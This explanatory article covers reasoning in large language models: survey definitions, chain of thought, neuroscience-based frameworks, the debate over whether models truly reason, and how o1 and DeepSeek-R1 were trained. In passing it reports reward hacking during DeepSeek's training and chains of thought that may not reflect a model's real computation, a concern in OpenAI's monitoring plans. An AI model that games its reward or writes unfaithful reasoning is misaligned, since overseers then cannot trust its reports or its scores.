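# Reasoning in large language models: what surveys count as reasoning, how it is tested, and how it differs from human reasoning

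## What do surveys count as reasoning?

Reasoning, in research on artificial intelligence, means drawing a conclusion from information that does not already state it, often in several steps. Much of this research has concerned large language models (LLMs), the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, since about 2022, when researchers noticed that the largest LLMs solved more arithmetic and logic problems if they wrote out intermediate steps before the answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the so-called reasoning models, which developers train to write such steps at length. Many surveys have since classified kinds of reasoning, compared methods for improving it and discussed how far it resembles human thought. Because they define reasoning differently, the same result can count as reasoning in one survey and not in another.

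### Next-token prediction and chain of thought

An LLM is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, points out that any reasoning an LLM does comes from this loop.

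A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes between the question and the final answer. A model that must answer at once has a single pass through the network to find the first token of its answer. If it writes out steps first, each step becomes part of the input to the next pass, so later tokens can build on earlier results. Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a word problem from Jason Wei and colleagues, who proposed the technique: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each; how many does he have now? If the prompt contains a few examples with the working included (two cans of three make six, and five plus six make eleven), the model writes similar working for a new problem, and its scores on arithmetic, symbolic and commonsense tasks rise, sometimes steeply. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues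 then got the same effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites a theoretical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers, the type of network LLMs use, can solve a strictly larger class of problems with a chain of thought than in a single step.

The steps a model writes are distinct from the computation inside its network. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A representation of Texas formed inside the network first and led to Austin, but the model never wrote "Texas". A model can also write a fluent chain of thought that has little to do with its answer. Anthropic treats it as an open question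 whether its own models' written steps report the actual ones or give a plausible argument for a conclusion already reached. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely the written steps match the actual ones.

Most studies measure reasoning with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for instance, consists of arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right.

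### Deduction, induction and abduction

Logicians distinguish three ways of drawing a conclusion from information (deduction, induction and abduction), and nearly every survey repeats the distinction. Huang and Chang give an everyday example of each. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If all mammals have kidneys and all whales are mammals, then all whales have kidneys. In induction, past observations make a conclusion likely. If every winged creature seen so far was a bird, the next one is probably a bird, though it could be a bat. In abduction, the conclusion is the best explanation of what someone has observed. If a car will not start and there is a puddle under the engine, the radiator has probably sprung a leak.

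*Beyond Accuracy* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) describes induction a little differently, as the step from specific instances to a general conclusion. It also gives an example that shows how induction differs from deduction. If crows and peacocks share some property, that is a reason to think all birds have it. When people learn that rabbits have it too, they find the argument about birds weaker, presumably because the property no longer looks specific to birds. A valid deduction, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises are added.

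Huang and Chang also distinguish formal reasoning, which follows fixed rules, from informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. They observe that researchers writing about LLMs mostly mean informal reasoning, often without saying so. Their own focus is "informal deductive reasoning", an awkward category because a deductive conclusion must be true if the premises are, but informal reasoning lacks the rules that would guarantee this. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, compares their definitions and concludes that the meaning of the word "is not clear at all".

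### Four definitions compared

The four surveys below span the years from the first chain-of-thought papers to 2026. *Nature's Insight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers AI agents, which are systems that perceive and act, and takes its definition of reasoning from neuroscience.

| Survey | What reasoning is | Does it need new information? | Does plain recall count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chang | Thinking logically and systematically, from evidence and past experience, to a conclusion or decision | No such condition | The definition is silent; the discussion contrasts memorised patterns with "true reasoning" |
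| Mondorf and Plank | The process of drawing conclusions from available information | No such condition | The definition is silent; the discussion treats memorisation as the rival explanation |
| Liu and colleagues | A process that is hybrid, recursive and multistep | Yes, though known facts in a new arrangement will do | No |
| Anand and colleagues | Structured transformation of given information, visible mainly in what a model does | No such condition | The definition is silent, but recall transforms nothing |

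Surveys disagree most deeply over whether reasoning is a process or a pattern of behaviour. Mondorf and Plank treat it as a process, and separate reasoning performance, which is accuracy or speed, from reasoning behaviour, which is how a system arrives at its answer. Anand and colleagues judge reasoning by whether a model can be observed to sustain a coherent chain of inference, combine scattered information, apply an abstraction in another domain, and revise a conclusion when new evidence arrives. They call LLM reasoning "a family of scaffolded behaviors", because prompts, external memory, training signals and the test itself all shape it. A program that looked up every answer to a test in a table would not count as reasoning under a process definition, whatever its score, but a behavioural definition would rule it out only once somebody changed the questions. However, Anand and colleagues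 also ask whether models perform structured reasoning or only simulate its visible results, a question about process that a behavioural definition cannot settle.

Only Liu and colleagues require reasoning to involve new information, and they define this broadly, counting three kinds of novelty. The first is novel data from outside, as when a doctor meets symptoms that fit no earlier case. The second, which they call context-independent knowledge, is a principle the reasoner already had but was not using, as when a mathematician applies graph theory to a problem in network security. The third is a change to existing beliefs, as when someone infers from a parked car that a friend is at home, then hears that the friend took an Uber. Because the second kind includes knowledge the reasoner already had, the condition excludes little except repetition. A proof from axioms learned decades ago meets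 it, and so does the syllogism about whales if the reasoner had never put its premises together.

That exclusion still matters for LLMs because a model's training data may contain the test problem. Liu and colleagues say that a thought process which only returns prior knowledge, without rearranging it, is a learned or reflexive response. The Dallas example is close to the line between recall and reasoning because it joins two facts that appear many times in any LLM's training data. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases better by treating the difference as one of degree. It defines recall as needing little or no transformation of stored information, and reasoning as composing or transforming information through inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state. Most tasks need both, so the paper places benchmarks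 on a continuum. The Dallas question would be near the recall end because it takes only one step beyond recall, while a long proof would be much closer to the reasoning end.

They acknowledge that their measure is limited because a model may perform less transformation than a task demands. A model that saw the proof in training can reproduce it without deriving it and get the same benchmark score.

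### Three principles and four types

Liu and colleagues offer the most elaborate framework of the four, which takes three principles from Daniel Krawczyk's 2017 textbook *Reasoning: The Neuroscience of How We Think*. Reasoning is hybrid because it combines prior knowledge with new information, as when a person chooses clothes using both past experience and today's forecast. It is recursive because its output, whether a thought or an action, can become the input to the next round. It is multistep because it moves through an ordered series of stages towards a conclusion. A chain of thought fits the recursive and multistep principles closely, because each written step returns to the network as input. Liu and colleagues compare it with the way people work serially through problems too large for their limited attention.

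They also supply mathematics, most of it from the theory that the brain works by probabilistic inference. Its core is Bayes' theorem,

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D),

where H is a hypothesis and D the data. P(H) is the belief before the data arrive and P(H|D) the belief afterwards. Take the friend with the parked car and invent some numbers. Before looking, an observer gives even odds that the friend is in. The car stands outside 90% of the time when the friend is home and 30% of the time otherwise. Seeing the car raises the probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The news about the Uber, which would be very unlikely if the friend were in, then pushes it close to zero.

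The other equations extend this idea. In predictive coding, the brain compares each sensory input x with its prediction x̂ and adjusts its internal model to reduce the error, x − x̂. Exact Bayesian updating usually requires too much computation, so the brain is assumed to hold an approximate belief Q(H) and to reduce free energy. Liu and colleagues write free energy as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q(H) and P(H|D), which measures how much the two distributions differ. (The standard formula also includes the term −log P(D), but omitting it does not change the best Q because the term does not depend on Q.) Finally, the agent picks the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

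On this basis they sketch an agent with five modules: one for sensory input, one that converts the inputs to a common format, a knowledge base, a foundation model such as an LLM, and a reasoning module. The reasoning module handles four types of reasoning, selecting rules for the task and writing its results back into the knowledge base.

- Perceptual reasoning draws conclusions from sight, hearing and touch. Liu and colleagues include the detection of analogies and of shared features, as in visual puzzles.
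- Dimensional reasoning deals with space, time and hierarchies, for example rotating an object in the mind or predicting how a moving system will develop.
- Logical reasoning comprises deduction, induction and abduction.
- Interactive reasoning takes place in an exchange with people, other agents or an environment, where the reasoner adapts to what comes back.

The case for these four types has to rest on evidence about the brain, because the division can't be derived from the equations. Bayes' theorem applies equally to a blurred photograph and to a detective's list of suspects.

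### Does the brain divide reasoning this way?

Liu and colleagues say their four types of reasoning reflect distinct functional subsystems in the human brain, but their own text only partly supports this. They link perceptual reasoning to the occipital and parietal lobes, and dimensional reasoning to the parietal cortex, the prefrontal cortex and the medial temporal lobe, so the two types share the parietal cortex. They name no region in their descriptions of logical and interactive reasoning, although elsewhere they call the prefrontal cortex the hub of logical thought. They assign two types to each of the seven established models of cognition they classify, and count six of the seven as interactive. The caption to their overview diagram lists a fifth type, relational reasoning, which the main text includes in perceptual reasoning. They credit the types to Krawczyk's textbook and a 2017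 article by Brenden Lake and colleagues, but the article is about building machines that learn and think like people and is a poor source for a claim about anatomy.

The placement of methods is even odder. Liu and colleagues classify "lingual" methods under perception because text is a kind of input. That category therefore includes chain-of-thought prompting and the training method of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model known for its results in mathematics.

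Brain imaging gives some support for dividing reasoning into types, though along different lines. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* summarises a meta-analysis of deduction studies by Prado and colleagues, which found a core system, mostly on the left side of the brain, with other regions also active depending on whether the problem concerns propositions, categories or relations. Earlier results had looked so scattered that the neuroscientist Vinod Goel doubted whether deduction had a single system. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* reviews four studies that compared deduction with induction. All four found somewhat different activity, and three of them used identical materials and changed only the question. A classification based on brain activity would therefore have to split the logical type.

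Other findings link types of reasoning that the framework separates. Liu and colleagues class analogy as perceptual reasoning and deduction as logical reasoning, but *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* attributes both abilities to one network. In the experiment behind *Seeing inferences*, people watched scenes without words and ruled out one of two possibilities. The network active during this deduction closely resembled the one for verbal reasoning. Drawing a conclusion from a scene may therefore involve much the same computation as drawing one from a sentence, which would blur the border between perceptual and logical reasoning.

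Brain evidence supports some of the boundaries between types of reasoning. According to *Shaping the physical world to our ends*, reasoning about tools and physical actions, solving unfamiliar abstract problems and working out other people's intentions engage distinct brain networks. Working out intentions is part of interactive reasoning, so the social part of that type has some anatomical support. But specialisation has limits. *Distinct and shared neural resources* reports that regions which respond to the movement of physical objects also respond more strongly when people must remember more locations in a grid.

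The evidence supports several partly overlapping systems, but not these four in particular. The framework is more useful for sorting tasks by what the reasoner receives and whether it can act. When it is used this way, dimensional reasoning fits most easily under perceptual reasoning, because many tests of space and time use pictures or video.

### One fault, four types

The types of reasoning overlap even as labels for tasks. Suppose a washing machine stops with water still in the drum. A model receives a photograph of the back of the machine and may ask the owner to try three things.

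The model uses perceptual reasoning to identify a grey hose in the photograph that seems to have a kink. It uses dimensional reasoning to work out that the hose runs from the pump up to the drain, and that the machine stopped after washing but before spinning. From these facts it infers by abduction that the hose may be blocked or the pump may have failed. It then deduces that a pump with no power will make no sound when the owner selects the drain programme, and suggests this as a test. The owner tries it and hears a hum. Using interactive reasoning, the model drops the hypothesis that the pump has failed, asks the owner to straighten the hose and waits for the result. If the machine drains now and on the next two washes, the model can conclude by induction that the kink was to blame.

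If a model misdiagnoses a fault from a photograph, its final score doesn't show which step failed. It may have misread the photograph but reasoned correctly from there. Mondorf and Plank distinguish core tasks, which try to isolate one ability, as a syllogism does, from integrated tasks, which need several at once. Fault-finding is an integrated task, like most reasoning outside a test. Mondorf and Plank's survey covers only core tasks in logic, mathematics and causation.

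Other authors divide the field differently. Huang and Chang add analogical, causal and probabilistic reasoning to the classic three types. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) lists deductive, inductive, probabilistic and causal reasoning, and groups analogical and relational reasoning as a fifth skill. Anand and colleagues list nine paradigms, which mix subjects such as mathematics with methods such as retrieval. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) separates embodied from non-embodied reasoning. These lists serve different purposes, and no experiment could show that one of them is right. A claim that models are good or bad at "reasoning" means little unless its author specifies which list and which tasks it refers to.

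### Do models really reason?

People in this dispute tend to conflate two questions. The behavioural question is whether a model reaches correct conclusions on new problems, and still does so when irrelevant details change. The mechanistic question is what computation inside the network produces those conclusions. Mondorf and Plank's classification of evaluation methods helps to separate the two. Final answers, written rationales and dialogues with the model provide evidence about behaviour. Only mechanistic evaluation, which examines the network's attention patterns and activations, bears directly on the computation. However, their definition of "reasoning behaviour" unhelpfully covers both.

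The early surveys argued mainly from how LLMs behaved. Huang and Chang listed three signs that LLMs reason, but found none of them sufficient: high scores might come from rules of thumb, the steps that LLMs wrote out were sometimes wrong or inconsistent, and making errors like those of people, a resemblance only in some respects, proved little. They also counted two findings against reasoning. LLMs failed at planning tasks that people find easy, and their accuracy varied with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data. Huang and Chang concluded that it was too early to decide whether LLMs reason, though the models of the time were clearly not capable of robust reasoning. Two years later, Mondorf and Plank judged that LLMs were closer to "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues' term for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them.

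Those verdicts concerned GPT-4 and earlier models, and the behavioural evidence has changed since. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The model could not have memorised the proof, because none existed. In 2025, however, researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the result came from a training quirk in models now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

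Success of this kind does not show what mechanism produced it, and Højer makes the most formal case against calling that mechanism "reasoning". He argues that an LLM is a Markov kernel, a function κ that maps each context x, up to some maximum length, to a probability distribution over next tokens. To be logical, this function would have to meet two conditions. If t rewrites a context without changing its logic, the distributions κ(·|x) and κ(·|t(x)) should differ by no more than a small amount ε. If y follows from x by a valid rule, the probability κ(y|x) should be at least 1 − δ, with δ close to zero. Training on text fits the model to the data but enforces neither condition, so any logical consistency is a statistical regularity that the model picked up. Højer prefers to call what LLMs do "inference", a term with a settled meaning in statistics.

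The kernel description fits any machine with finite memory, including one that runs a flawless proof checker, so it cannot by itself distinguish reasoners from non-reasoners. The argument therefore depends on the claim about training. That claim suits models that learn only to predict text. It is less secure for reasoning models because, as Kempt and Lavie describe, their developers also reward answers that a program has verified as correct. How small ε and δ become under such training has to be measured. Since both are properties of a model's output, measuring them would answer the behavioural question but not the question about mechanism.

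Kempt and Lavie take the opposing view that a model learns reasoning as a behaviour, first by imitating people who think aloud and then by refining what works. They argue that, unlike a parrot, the model gains information from its own text when it tries a path, detects an error and starts again. They call this simulated reasoning and count it as a subset of human reasoning. They grant that it is brittle because it lacks grounding in the physical world and common sense.

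Their argument relies on the written steps, which are weak evidence. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. In experiments at New York University, models could use strings of dots in place of a readable chain of thought. Kambhampati hypothesizes that models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching, and that the intermediate tokens help the model retrieve information, much as mumbling might jog a person's memory. Researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that negative findings, particularly those from smaller open models, may not apply to the latest commercial models, whose workings are secret.

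Even if Kambhampati is right that models match patterns, it doesn't follow that they don't reason, unless people do something different. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested 142 people and 46 LLMs on everyday scenarios with two possible completions. Both groups answered correctly that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but tended to answer incorrectly when the soup was on the table, where it gets colder. People were right 71% of the time overall, and their accuracy varied with details that should not matter, such as whether the thing to the north of Ali was a city or a painting. The model whose errors best matched theirs was gemma-4-12b, whose accuracy across categories had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy.

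Studdiford and Lupyan then located neurons in the models that respond to the specific content of a scenario and others that respond to its abstract structure, and disturbed each group in turn. The models had both kinds of representation, but the content-sensitive neurons contributed most to making their answers resemble human ones. This is direct evidence about mechanism in LLMs, but the inference to people is indirect because researchers can't switch off people's neurons to check. The finding also explains human-like answers better than correct ones, since gemma-4-12b scored only 61%, while DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) scored higher but answered less like people.

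Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. That position is workable in mathematics, where others can check a proof. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, grants that a black box can be useful, citing Google's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. But she wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them even in fields where no one can verify the result. If a model gets one problem right for the wrong reasons, there is little assurance that it will get the next one right.

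## What set o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 apart from earlier models?

Earlier LLMs could write a chain of thought when prompted, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were trained differently. Their developers used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that scored well. Developers had applied this method to LLMs before, but as *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) recounts, mainly to make chatbots follow instructions and suit human preferences. They rewarded the reasoning models mainly for solving problems. OpenAI kept most of its training method secret and DeepSeek published one, so outsiders know far more about R1 than about o1 or o3.

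### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. It said that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one was failing. Two charts show that o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose with the computation used for reinforcement learning and with the computation the model used while answering (test-time compute). Both charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the computation by the same factor and so adds more computation than the step before.

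OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm or problems it used to train o1, how it computed rewards, or the model's size. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary written by the model, citing user experience, competitive advantage and safety monitoring. OpenAI wanted to read the chains for signs of behavior such as manipulating a user, and reasoned that this would work only if the chains had not been trained to look acceptable. It acknowledged that this also assumes the chains faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. But chains without such training might contain things OpenAI did not want users to see. Researchers who tried to reproduce o1 from the little OpenAI had disclosed experimented with tree search and teams of cooperating models, but R1 later worked without either.

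OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, again mainly through benchmark scores, including a record on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, a newsletter article on the announcement, warns that readers often miss what the shading means in OpenAI's bar charts for these models. The solid part of each bar shows the accuracy of a single answer, and the shaded part shows the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 answers.

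### R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), released that January, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained the model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature in September. DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. Developers usually fine-tune such a base model on worked solutions before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step because it hypothesized that human solutions would limit what the model tried. People's written solutions also tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them.

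R1-Zero's prompt specified only that it write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own tags. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, a program scored them, and the algorithm adjusted the network using the scores. Over 10,400 steps, its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, although no one had given it examples of self-correction.

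DeepSeek's model learned to use longer answers without being shown how, but the engineers influenced when this happened. At step 8,200 of training, they doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and Guo and colleagues report that both accuracy and length jumped as a result. The word "wait" had been rare until about then and surged after step 8,000, which DeepSeek presents as an "aha moment". DeepSeek attributes the longer reasoning solely to the model's own adaptation.

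Another possible explanation is that R1-Zero learned these habits from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek found that some web pages in its base model's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers can't have included o1's chains of thought, because the data end in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before o1, and its AIME score reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. However, the training data for DeepSeek's base model also included a great deal of mathematics and code with the working shown. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning selects the good ones.

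The source of the training questions is less clear. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, said they came "from unknown sources". DeepSeek has since listed 88,000 questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 8,000 on fixing bugs. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which DeepSeek counts as 1.6 passes through the data. That would mean about 208,000 different questions.

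### Group-relative policy optimisation

The algorithm behind both R1-Zero and R1 is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It grades each answer against the other answers to the same question. If the rewards for a group of answers are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely in that context and the tokens of the wrong answers less likely.

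With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one, where p is the share of answers that are correct. A single success among 16 attempts therefore has an advantage of +3.87, more than twice that of one among four, so the model learns most from rare successes on hard questions. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

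Two further terms keep each update small. For every answer, GRPO computes the ratio ρ between its probability under the new network and under the old one, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD.

The clip function keeps ρ within the stated limits, so raising the probability of a good answer beyond 1 + ε times its old value does not increase the objective further. D measures how far the network has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for that distance. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point in small stages.

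An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. The reward is hard to predict from part of a long chain of thought because the model may later reject its earlier steps. GRPO does not need the second network. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO's main benefit was that it needed less computation.

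### Why checkable answers matter

Training R1-Zero required scoring more than five million answers (512 at each of 10,400 steps), far too many for people to score. A second neural network could do it, but the model might learn to exploit that network's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen when it used a network trained to judge helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's results on programming problems got worse.

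DeepSeek used fixed rules to score the model's answers on reasoning tasks. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, ran code against test cases, and checked which option the model had picked in a multiple-choice question. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that human preferences are subjective, whereas mathematics and coding problems have answers that a program can verify.

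This requirement determined what R1 could practise. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them. It did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where tests exist but take a long time to run. R1 improved only modestly in that area over DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base. It fixed 49.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues, compared with 42.0% for V3. DeepSeek had no dependable automatic reward for writing.

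Rules that check only the answer also leave the reasoning unchecked. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes two faults a chain of thought can have. It may be easy for a third party to check but have no influence on the model's answer, or it may determine the answer but be too vague to check. In the paper's experiments, rewarding outcomes alone did not prevent either fault.

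### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. The model also followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages.

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, an LLM rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on thousands of these examples.
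2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** The rules were much as before, with an extra reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. This reward made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance.
3. **Fine-tuning on a larger set.** The model from the second stage wrote several answers to each of many questions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set.
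4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** Rules scored the reasoning tasks, and neural networks scored helpfulness and harmlessness. To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek used the preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

The table gives results from *DeepSeek-R1* after each stage. Codeforces is a site for programming competitions with chess-style ratings. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often another LLM prefers the model's answer to a rival's.

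| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scored nearly as well as R1 on the AIME and did better on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%). The later training stages mostly improved the model's programming and made it pleasant to use. They also led R1 to write "I" often in its reasoning, where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or no pronoun, because DeepSeek had found that users like reasoning in the first person. DeepSeek warns that this style is a result of its own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. R1's resemblance to a person thinking aloud is therefore poor evidence that it thinks like one.

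DeepSeek says training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, not including the cost of training the base model. It also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's output. This worked better than training the smaller model with reinforcement learning. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while the same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

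### The first results and how the companies measured them

The scores that made o1 and R1 famous depended heavily on how many answers each model was allowed to give. Those scores are now out of date, and OpenAI lists o1 as deprecated.

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer (%) | AIME 2024, majority of 64 (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as tested by OpenAI | 9.3 | 13.4 | 808 |
| o1, September 2024 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 1,673 |
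| o1, December 2024 | 79.2 | not given | 2,061 |
| R1, January 2025 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 2,029 |

OpenAI tested o1 at its highest setting for test-time compute. When o1 wrote 1,000 answers to each AIME question and a learned scoring function picked the best, its score rose to 93%. In the Codeforces simulation, it could submit ten solutions to each problem. A version with extra programming training scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems when allowed 50 submissions per problem, which placed it at about the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

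DeepSeek generated 64 answers of up to 32,768 tokens to each AIME question and reported the average accuracy. For Codeforces, it used problems from ten second-division contests and generated 16 answers to each. It took the December figures for o1 from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the Codeforces ratings are only loosely comparable. R1's lead over o1 on the 2024 AIME is less than a tenth of a question on a 15-question paper.

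DeepSeek filtered test questions out of its training data, but admits that its filter could not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a more reliable test because it took place after R1's training, so R1's result did not come from memorised questions. R1 scored 75%, roughly equal to o1's 80%.

### Test-time compute and long chains

Three surveys from 2025 each emphasised a different feature of the new models. In *Towards Large Reasoning Models*, Fengli Xu and colleagues focused on scaling computation in both training and answering, the two trends in OpenAI's charts. In *Towards Reasoning Era*, Qiguang Chen and colleagues defined the models by their long chains of thought, which involve deeper reasoning, more exploration of alternatives and more reflection on earlier steps than short ones. Zhong-Zhi Li and colleagues described a move from fast "System 1" to slow "System 2" thinking.

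DeepSeek's measurements help to show how the first two descriptions are related. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Models can also use test-time compute to generate many separate answers, but taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem used more tokens in total than R1 and barely improved GPT-4o's score. In a long chain, the model can notice an error and go back, whereas separate answers cannot build on one another. The comparison shows that more computation was not enough without training that taught the model to use it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because R1 and GPT-4o also differ in their networks and training.

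### Does the System 2 analogy hold?

Daniel Kahneman popularised the terms System 1 and System 2, which come from psychology. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, while System 2 is slow and effortful, and can check and overrule intuitions. R1's behaviour fits this contrast in one respect, because it adjusts its effort to the problem. It uses fewer than 100 tokens to add one and one, and more than 18,000 on the hardest competition problems, though it sometimes overthinks easy problems.

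The analogy with System 1 and System 2 is weaker as a description of what happens inside the model. R1 is a single network, with no second system supervising the first, and it produces the word "wait" by the same computation as any other token. The slow style also existed before reinforcement learning, which supposedly introduced it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,048 answers to the hardest questions of the 2024 AIME from base models without reinforcement learning. The correct answers included long chains of thought in which the model reflected on its own work. If reinforcement learning made such chains frequent but did not create them, "moving from System 1 to System 2" is a misleading description.

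Experiments with corrupted reasoning traces at Kambhampati's laboratory suggest that slow output does not guarantee careful thought. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, described o1 as "let's think step by step" applied both in training and in answering. This description fits the evidence without implying that o1 is a new kind of mind.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

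Yue and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, found those chains while investigating what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Reinforcement learning might teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce now and then.

To distinguish between these possibilities, they used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's k answers is correct. If each answer has an independent probability p of being correct, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large k indicates which problems a model can solve at all.

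Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) is 2%, but its chance of solving a given problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 99%. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises to 45%, while average pass@256 falls to 50%. Someone who looked only at pass@1 would see a much better model and miss that it can no longer solve the second problem.

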